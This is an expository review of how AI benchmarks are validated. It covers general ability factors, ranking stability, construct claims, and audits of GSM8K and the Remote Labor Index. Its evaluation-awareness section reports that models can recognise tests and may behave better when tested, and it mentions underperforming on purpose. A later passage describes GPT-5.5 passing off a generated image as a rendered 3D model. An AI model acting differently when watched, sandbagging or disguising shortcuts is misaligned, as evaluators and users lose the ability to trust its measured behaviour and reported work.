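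Kearns acknowledges that the study is observational, that it explored the data instead of testing a theory stated in advance, and that it used one benchmark of rather contrived tasks. Another limit is that many of the 4,395 models share a base model. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, because developers can train a small model on far more text than a large one.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), by contrast, extracted eight factors and found that only one, truthfulness and following instructions, correlated noticeably with model size (.72), and a single model largely drove that correlation. The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variance in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on. However, the later group contains only four models, which can produce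 at most three components, so even random scores would give the first component a large share. The number of capabilities an analysis finds depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes.

### Models can recognise tests

People know when they are taking a test, and models can increasingly tell too, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by collecting 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asking 12 models which were which. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from .76 to .89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three proprietary families.

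These figures describe what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Part of the ability also comes from recognising the look of a benchmark question, such as its lettered options. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for prompt format, the best open model reached only .622, and several that had seemed good at the task fell to about chance.

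A model may also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. In each model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above .7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs contained one. An evaluator who searches a model's reasoning for the word "test" will therefore miss cases where the model detected the test.

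Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' own statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. The two findings are compatible, since a note from the user may work as a hint to behave well, while a passing remark in the model's reasoning may not influence its answer. Neither study directly measured what happens when a model silently recognises a test.

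Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behavior worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, presenting harmful requests as hypothetical made signs of awareness about twice as common, and models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as from complying to refusing. A model may comply because it treats the scenario as fictional and therefore harmless, in which case the test overstates how dangerous the model is.

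### How this compares with people's reactions

People also react to being studied. They may try to make a good impression, guess what the researcher hopes to find, or work harder because someone is watching. Models show something similar on questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Salecha and colleagues found models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they saw more items. The shift was larger in more capable models.

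In human testing, awareness of being tested is roughly constant. The people in the validation sample knew they were taking a test, as do the people who take it later, so the norms already include any effect of knowing. Models differ in their ability to recognise a test, and this ability tends to grow with each release, which can break measurement invariance between models. Suppose two models would both do something harmful in 10% of real cases, but each behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If the older model recognises 30% of tests and the newer one 80%, they will misbehave in 7% and 2% of test cases, respectively. The newer model will look more than three times as safe even though both behave the same in real use.

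A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters less for mathematics problems, since it still has to find the answer, although it could underperform on purpose or look for the published solution. Recognition is a larger threat to tests of honesty, bias and harmful behaviour. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

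### What researchers can do with models but not with people

Testing models also avoids some of psychology's long-standing difficulties. A person who has answered one question remembers it while answering the next. Meyer and colleagues presented every item to the models in a fresh context, then checked their main result under ten combinations of context, answer method and option order. Testing those ten combinations on people would take ten comparable groups.

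Researchers can also go back and test earlier versions of a model, whereas psychologists can follow a child for years but can't retest the child at an earlier age. Heidari and colleagues tested two Olmo models, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. The internal difference between test prompts and real ones was already present after pretraining and became clearer after training on example conversations.

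The greatest advantage of testing models instead of people is that researchers can intervene on them. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity is hard to apply to people, because nobody can raise a person's reasoning ability without changing anything else. Sühr and colleagues, who adopt this account, point out that researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or context and check whether its scores change as predicted. For example, they could train one copy of a model on arithmetic and leave another unchanged. The trained copy should then score higher on a valid arithmetic benchmark but about the same on a reading benchmark.

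Researchers can also train all the models on the same kind of task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from earlier practice. This changes the construct from what a model can do on release to what it can do after equal preparation, which is reasonable if they disclose it.

Interventions on models can change more than intended. Training on arithmetic, for example, may also change how a model formats its answers. When Heidari and colleagues pushed models' internal activity towards the pattern associated with tests, the outputs mentioned testing more often, but strong pushes made some models return empty or garbled text. Most of these methods also need access that the developers of proprietary models don't give outsiders. Open models therefore offer the best opportunities for validation, but the results may not carry over to the most capable models.

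### Should researchers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests for constructs on which models differ. Anxiety, for example, may be meaningless for a model, and some useful dimensions of model behaviour may have no human counterpart. Freiesleben prefers to start from a mature theory of human cognition, because readers will give a word like "reasoning" its human meaning anyway.

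Their positions are closer than they seem, because researchers can use psychology's theories without using its tests. Freiesleben considers whether researchers could simply give models established intelligence tests, such as the Wechsler scales, and answers that many conditions of validity depend on the test-taker. For instance, a model may have been trained on the test items. Sühr and colleagues accept that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to fit what psychologists know about that trait in people. Both would reject the inference that a model has human-like intelligence because it scores high on an IQ test.

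They differ on where to look for constructs, and there is some evidence on this question. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac assigned leaderboard tasks to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben recommends, and could not get an acceptable fit for 591 models. They ended up with two factors, one of which influenced every task. This is evidence against the theory as a description of models, but it isn't decisive because Ilić and Gignac sorted existing tasks by their descriptions instead of designing tasks to measure each ability.

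Developing constructs and tests specifically for models has its own difficulties. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire written for models, but the models' self-reports still differed from their behavior. Analysts also have to name the factors they extract from existing benchmarks, and they tend to choose human terms, such as "comprehension", which bring back the assumptions that a new construct was supposed to avoid.

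The case against human tests is strongest for questionnaires about personality and attitudes, where response bias is large and there is no correct answer to check against. Researchers have good reason to stop using those to measure a model's character. A human exam can still serve as a set of tasks if researchers limit their claims to performance on those tasks. They can report that a model answers 90% of bar exam questions correctly without a theory of legal ability, but they need evidence from legal work to claim that it is as competent as a lawyer. Theories of human ability are most useful for these broader claims, because they list what people expect of a competent lawyer, and researchers can test the model for each of those things.

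## Does a benchmark that only ranks models need a construct?

In much of machine learning research, researchers propose a method, compare its accuracy with that of earlier methods on a fixed set of test items, and keep it if it scores higher. If they only want to find the better method, it isn't obvious why the benchmark has to measure a hidden trait, or why its developers should answer questions written for psychologists.

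Benchmarking began as a reaction against broad claims. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had repeatedly promised more than they delivered and the agency had struggled to judge their progress. Researchers got a narrow problem with public training data, and evaluators scored their programs on data the programs had not seen. In MNIST, a later benchmark of this kind, programs identify handwritten digits in small images, and checking their answers doesn't require a nomological network.

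### Explanation and prediction

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares errors in social psychology and machine learning research. Psychologists mainly want to explain behaviour. They typically fit a simple statistical model to experimental data and interpret its parameters as causes and effects, so a bad measure leads to a wrong explanation. Machine learning researchers want a function that predicts well on new data. They traditionally assume that the function's error is close to the lowest achievable, but not that the function resembles the process that produced the data.

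Machine learning researchers can make the same mistakes as psychologists despite this difference in aims. Psychologists may search for an analysis that reaches statistical significance, and machine learning researchers may search for a setup in which their method beats the best earlier one. In both fields, researchers decide how to filter data after seeing results, use unrepresentative samples, draw comparisons from too little data and generalize too far. These errors can occur even when a test isn't meant to measure a hidden trait, so they also affect benchmarks used only for ranking.

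Hullman and colleagues also argue that benchmark results are hard to refute. If researchers report that a new algorithm reaches 90% on a fixed dataset, new data can't contradict them, because dataset developers rarely describe the source population well enough for anyone to draw a second sample. The researchers have contributed a useful tool, but not yet a finding about anything beyond that dataset. Yet they often describe the result more broadly, for example by saying that a model is good at "reading comprehension" when it can answer the questions without using the passage. Someone who makes that claim can no longer defend the benchmark as only about prediction.

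### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts the common criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research and encourage gaming. Researchers also put test data on the internet and reused it for years, when according to statistical theory they should have locked it away. Hardt argues that benchmarks worked anyway because rankings of models replicate on new data even though scores don't. Researchers deciding which method to build on can make progress with rankings alone, and Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

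The classic evidence comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with tiny images in ten classes. Researchers had tuned models on both for almost a decade, so high scores might have reflected adaptation to those particular images. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, and followed the original labelling instructions.

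Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
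| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts:

new error − original error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the advantage that models had on the original images because researchers had tuned them on those images. The distribution gap is the extra difficulty of the new images. Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from drawing a particular set of new images. With 10,000 images, it is about one percentage point either way, far too little to explain the drop.

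If tuning were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, since researchers had spent longer adapting them to the test. In fact, they tended to lose less. The two sets of scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × original accuracy

Any positive *b* keeps the models in the same order, whatever the value of *a*. Here *b* was about 1.1 for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, for example, grew from 26.4 points on the old test to 28.2 on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

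The order was easy to preserve because the models covered a decade of research and differed widely in accuracy. It was less stable at the top, where researchers compete for first place. PNASNet's lead of 0.4 points over NASNet-A disappeared on the new images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large improvements carry over to new data, but weak evidence that the leader on a benchmark is the best model.

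Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, used a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs drastically from it. When they trained important model designs from the ImageNet years on this dataset, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) also found that changing the mix of test data, such as its difficulty, affected rankings less than it affected scores.

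*ImageNot* trained every model design on the same data. Evaluators of language models usually compare finished products, which companies have trained on different and often secret data.

### When rankings disagree

Hardt acknowledges that the stability of the ImageNet years doesn't extend to language model benchmarks that combine many tasks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's tau of .52 between rankings. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Rankings from benchmarks on the same subject didn't agree much more closely. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of .55 with each other, lower than their average of .64 with common-sense benchmarks.

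Unequal preparation is one likely cause. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another because its developers trained it more on tasks like those in the test. Such preparation is broader than contamination, since the training data need not contain any test items. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. When Zhang and colleagues did this, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau reached .76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, on average.

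Fine-tuning isn't always possible, because it requires access to the model and training examples. Zhang and colleagues also left out several benchmarks where it gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no such training examples and also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. Zhang and colleagues' 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Large models beat tiny ones at most tasks once both are fine-tuned, so the rankings would probably agree less among models of similar size.

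More importantly, equal preparation changes what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues say it reveals "model potential", and report that a single component explains 86% of the variance in scores after fine-tuning. Potential is itself a construct, because researchers infer it from the pattern of scores. A company that will train a model further needs the ranking by potential. One that will use a model unchanged needs a ranking of models as released, so people still have to say what they want to rank models by.

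Hardt's other explanation is the way leaderboards combine tasks. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on two of them, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join. They come last on the two benchmarks where A is ahead, but on the third they place between B and A, which moves A from second to fourth. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this particular problem.

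### Stable rankings with the wrong label

A ranking can be repeatable and still mislead people about what the benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept they were meant to measure. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because of formatting problems. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, but those meant to measure the same concept, such as reasoning, often agreed no more than those meant to measure different concepts. Among benchmarks of bias or of refusing harmful requests, many correlations were near zero or negative.

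A shared scoring format sometimes predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues tested both predictors on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient for a shared format was .275, about twice that for a shared concept (.138). Diddee and colleagues also found that benchmarks on the same topic don't always rank models similarly.

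Their most practical example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of .15 (95% interval .07 to .23).

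This doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias. Bias may consist of several things that don't correlate, in which case other bias benchmarks are a poor standard of comparison. Desai and colleagues also didn't control for the general ability that raises scores on many benchmarks. But they report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model. A customer who picks the top model on BBQ to avoid bias may instead be picking the model that reasons best, and repeating the test on new items of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

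### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that some conclusions need no construct and set out when this is so. They begin with the empirical error, which is the average error on the items in the benchmark:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here f is the model, x<sub>i</sub> is an item, y<sub>i</sub> is its correct answer and n is the number of items. The function ℓ scores the difference between the model's answer and the correct one. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a program that misreads 13 of 1,000 digits has an empirical error of 1.3%. The expected error is the average over everything the evaluator could have drawn:

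R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A model's empirical error is a good estimate of its expected error on a randomly drawn item if the benchmark's items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. Under these conditions, evaluators can also infer which of two models has the lower expected error, as long as the difference between their empirical errors is large compared with its standard error.

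These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, an evaluator can reuse some test items, but may then need many more items for the same precision. But language model benchmarks often don't meet the conditions. Contamination means that the models are not independent of the items, and about two in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used convenience samples, which makes it hard to say what distribution the items came from.

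Any wider conclusion needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state and check. They write the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the conclusion. Researchers should define the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

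Their main case is the claim that rising ImageNet scores showed progress in image classification. This claim requires three inferences, the first being that results on the test images generalize to other images of the same kind. After years of reuse, the models were no longer independent of the test images, but the rebuilt test sets suggest that this hardly affected the rankings.

The rankings must then hold on other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 models kept almost the same order on other datasets. Scores are much less stable, since small distortions of the images can lower them sharply.

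Finally, researchers must argue that these benchmarks represent image classification itself, and that argument depends more on concepts than on data. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 90 dog breeds that its developers added to make the test harder. About 20% of its images have several plausible labels, but only one is counted as correct. To allow for this, the ImageNet competition let models make five guesses per image. Given a picture of a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none.

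Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to error rates in image classification generally, but that claims about how models rank are supported well enough for tracking engineering progress. Their position is close to Hardt's, except that they treat stable rankings as an assumption to check for each benchmark. Their other case shows why this check is necessary.

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how the children would be doing at 15. The best model for school grades scored .19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When researchers resampled the test data, the top-ranked model for grades changed more than half the time. The ranking was partly noise, but the uniformly low scores showed that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data usually available,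 though not that they are unpredictable in principle.

### How the evidence grows with the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they can't. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict scores on the textbook questions, an evaluator can estimate a model's textbook score from its Olympiad score even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is. To this extent, the objection is right that a useful benchmark doesn't need a construct.

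Salaudeen and colleagues work through claims that people might base on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Claim | Object of the claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately answers multiple-choice questions of this kind | A criterion, measured directly | The items cover the subjects properly, and the result holds wherever the claim is meant to apply |
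| Models with higher GPQA scores do better in a PhD qualifying exam | A different criterion | The same, plus evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results |
| The model is good at reasoning in general | A construct | The same kinds of support, plus evidence that the items capture the parts of reasoning, that scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and that they don't just reflect knowledge or memorization |

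GPQA's original paper reasonably supports the first of these claims, because experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. It doesn't show that scores predict results in other exams or agree with other tests of reasoning. Claims that only rank models still have to meet these requirements, although "model A beats model B on questions like these" needs much less evidence than "model A reasons better than model B".

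Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the steps of an argument may not connect even when there is evidence for each one. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model answers questions about supplied legal texts well. A law firm then uses a product based on the model to draft memos, has lawyers review them, and finds few errors in the reviewed memos. Both studies may be sound, but the firm tested a different system on a different task, so its result doesn't depend on the benchmark. To find out whether the benchmark's top model would also produce the best memos, the firm would have to compare several models under its own procedure.

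### Which of the six questions still apply?

None of these papers applies Flake and Fried's questions to rankings, but their findings suggest how the answers would change. The question about what was administered still applies in full. In Parupudi's experiment, replacing lettered options with digits changed which model came first, so a ranking reported without its settings is as hard to interpret as a score reported without them.

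The question about scoring applies with one exception. On a single benchmark, a change that preserves the order of the models, such as reporting errors instead of accuracy, can't affect the ranking. Partial credit, weights and averages of ranks can change it, and the evaluator still has to show that a small lead isn't due to chance. The question about modifications matters less if a change makes the items harder for all models alike. Recht and colleagues found roughly that pattern, but they had to test the same models on the old and new versions to find it, and evaluators of a modified benchmark would have to do the same.

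Authors who choose or create a benchmark only to rank models have to show that the models rank in much the same order on the tasks that matter to the reader. They don't have to show that scores reflect a hidden trait. If the benchmark is new, they can start by running existing models on both the benchmark and those tasks.

The question about the construct is the only one that developers can sometimes skip, and if they do, they must still describe the task and the population of items. A leaderboard called "accuracy on 500 tax returns from 2025" needs no theory of intelligence if readers use it to choose software for similar returns. If its owners rename it "financial reasoning", they have to define financial reasoning and provide evidence that accuracy on the tax returns measures it.

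## Does answering the questions improve measurement?

The six questions could improve measurement in two ways. Authors who answer them early may notice a fault in time to fix it, and readers who see the answers can discount a weak result or look for faults themselves. Applying the questions to finished benchmarks of very different kinds is one way to find out which faults they catch.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as animated advertisements and floor plans, which tests whether AI agents can do the work as well as the professionals who originally did it. Neither team used Flake and Fried's questions, so the table applies them by analogy. For GSM8K, the table also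 draws on an assessment by Bean and colleagues.

| Question | GSM8K: reported | GSM8K: missing | Remote Labor Index: reported | Remote Labor Index: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct | Multi-step mathematical reasoning with basic arithmetic | How much of the score depends on reading and how much on reasoning | Completing freelance projects from start to finish at a professional standard | How far results extend to remote work outside the 23 categories covered |
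| 2. Reasons for the measure | Faults of older datasets: small, repetitive, full of errors or too hard | Evidence that scores reflect reasoning elsewhere | Older tests of agents concentrate on software, research and writing | Evidence that scores predict which work clients hand over to AI |
| 3. What the models received | All the problems, the calculator and the sampling settings | A rule on whether other evaluators should supply a calculator | Prompts, tools, instructions for judges and 10 sample projects | The other 230 projects |
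| 4. Scoring | Share of correct final answers, mostly over three runs | A count of correct answers from faulty reasoning, and an analysis of errors | Share of projects that a majority of judges accepted, and the kinds of failure | Agreement corrected for chance, and a confidence interval for the main score |
| 5. Modifications | Repair or removal of disputed problems | How many problems changed | Exclusions and edits before the launch; new agent software and budgets in 2026 | An older model's score under the new conditions |
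| 6. New measure | A second round of checks on the answers | Comparison with scores on other reasoning tests | Use of real commissions, and audits of the judges | How often a second freelancer would match the original work |

### GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues described in detail how they made their problems. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, and workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, helped produce the rest. The full set has about 8,500 problems, including 1,000 in the test set. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. When the team checked a smaller subset afterwards, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. At that rate, about 17 test problems are faulty or ambiguous, so a half-point difference between two models that both score around 98% means very little.

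The problem writers could also start from questions that GPT-3 had generated, or use those questions unchanged. Cobbe and colleagues disclosed this but didn't say how many problems came from GPT-3. Those problems may have been easier to understand for the models they tested, which all belonged to the GPT-3 family. If each problem were labeled by origin, anyone could check this by comparing scores on the problems that came from GPT-3 with scores on the rest.

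Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, but it isn't part of the benchmark, so other evaluators can leave it out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), for example, ran GSM8K with models doing their own arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring software would evaluate for every model.

Reading is harder to separate from reasoning. Suppose a model has to understand a problem and then reason correctly, and the two kinds of failure are independent. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time scores 81%, and so does one that understands 81% of the problems and reasons perfectly about those. Someone trying to improve the models would need to know where each one fails. Bean and colleagues would label each problem by how much it demands of each skill, so that evaluators could see whether a model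 fails mostly on the problems that are hard to read.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on whether the model wrote out its steps. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it did and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. In another test, the model generated 100 solutions per problem and a second model, a verifier, picked the best. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that got one attempt. Two GSM8K scores can therefore be compared only if both are reported with the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them.

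Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They printed examples of the models' work but didn't count the errors by type. Bean and colleagues report that other researchers later sorted GSM8K errors into types and used the results to guide model improvements. The fourth question covers only how answers became a score, so authors could answer it fully without looking at why models failed.

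### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues based their definition of remote work on the 64 job categories of Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They left out categories that require physical labour, teamwork, contact with the client or a long wait for results. They also excluded most legal work because it involves personal information, and content writing because AI could already do many such projects. The benchmark covers 23 categories, including video, architecture, audio production and data analysis.

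Excluding writing from the benchmark makes AI look less capable of remote work than it is, while excluding teamwork and contact with clients probably makes it look more capable. If all 64 categories count equally and a model succeeds on 41.3% of projects in the 23 that the benchmark covers, its success rate across all 64 could be anywhere from 15% (if it fails every project in the other 41) to 79% (if it succeeds on all of them).

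The team acknowledged that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work they excluded. Later descriptions were less careful. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations behind the benchmark, describes the projects in its newsletter *AISN #76* as "designed to be representative of real remote work across the economy".

Even within the 23 categories, the projects aren't a random sample. Most came from freelancers who sold the team examples of past work for an average of $41, and people may prefer to sell work that turned out well or contains no confidential material. The team compared the average length of the projects with that of 275 jobs from a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers, and found them similar. Their comparison of project types is weaker because it counts Upwork's categories rather than its jobs, which, they note, lean more towards software.

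Because Mazeika and colleagues published so much detail, readers can check their figures. They report 240 projects, but the numbers they give for each source (207, 7 and 33) add up to 247. They put the number of eligible categories at 43 in one place and 45 in another, while their list of exclusions leaves 46. They also say they calculate scores from only the 230 private projects. But Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists scores of 2.08%, 4.17% and 6.25%, which match 5, 10 and 15 projects out of 240 but no whole number out of 230. The ten public projects therefore seem to count towards the score. None of this changes the results much.

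Judging was the hardest part. Trained evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Up to three people judged each one, taking 11 minutes on average, and the majority decided. They agreed in 94.4% of cases, but this is less impressive than it sounds because almost everything failed. If two judges each passed 2.9% of the deliverables at random, they would agree just as often:

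.971<sup>2</sup> + .029<sup>2</sup> = .944

The first scores ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, so the agreement rate provides little evidence that judges could recognize a success. The team also audited every deliverable that the judges had passed, and two members re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the rate of wrongful rejections was at most 5.8%. That is reassuring about most individual judgements but not about a score of 2.5%. If the judges had wrongly rejected even 3% of the deliverables, the true rate would be 5.5%, more than double the score.

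At a success rate of 41.3%, two judges passing work at random would agree about 52% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would be strong evidence of reliable judging. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves, because the early failures were easy to spot. In their analysis of about 400 evaluations, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupt or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

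### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two models on November 9. The results table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3%. If that score covers all 240 projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99 of them, compared with 6 for Manus, the best agent in October 2025. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for these scores, but the usual formula puts the standard error for 99 out of 240 at 3.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise of almost 39 points.

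The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the test conditions had changed by July 2026, so better models aren't the only possible cause.

| Condition | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; general scaffolds for the other models | Each developer's own coding agent, with an added tool for using a desktop |
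| Time per project | One hour by default in the computer-use scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Review before delivery | No separate reviewer | A second agent criticizes the work, and the first revises it |

Under the new conditions, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety found the reviewing agent especially useful, so part of the rise since October 2025 probably comes from the new conditions. Measuring how much would require running one of the original models under them. The $150 spending cap also matters for the economics, since it is three quarters of the median price the human professionals charged.

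Anthropic's table allows a better comparison between models. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, even though the table lists Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting and Fable 5.2 only at "high". Anthropic refers readers to the models' system card, a longer document on testing and safety, for the method. If the other conditions were the same, most of the 23-point difference reflects a better model. By contrast, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%) differ by a single project.

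Readers also need to know who judged the work. In July, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, after adjusting the agent's threshold to match the human judges on older models. On newer models, the agent passed more than twice as many projects as people did (17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8). In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of .90), so it is adequate for a leaderboard but not for estimating how much work AI can automate.

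Even with perfect judging, 41.3% of the projects could represent a larger or smaller share of their total value. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The gap may have narrowed since then, because by July the models' success rates were no longer lower on projects that took people more time, and those projects tend to cost more.

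It's also unclear how a person would score, because the human deliverable counts as a success by definition and Mazeika and colleagues report no results for a second freelancer given the same brief. If a second freelancer matched the original 80% of the time, 41.3% would be about half the human level rather than two fifths.

The rise is therefore good evidence that AI agents can now complete many self-contained digital projects that they failed a year earlier. It doesn't show that AI could take over 41% of remote jobs. That is consistent with Hong's finding that Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

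A smaller correction to the scores shows the value of reporting denominators. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but the Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Both scores fit this account, since 35 successes out of 218 is 16.1% and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%.

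### Lists written for machine learning

Bean and colleagues turned their review into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They ask authors to define the phenomenon, measure only that, build a representative dataset, explain any reuse of older data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Using these checklists would have exposed several gaps in GSM8K that Flake and Fried's questions cover only indirectly or not at all. The checklists include controlling for unrelated skills, keeping some items back and checking whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the construct.

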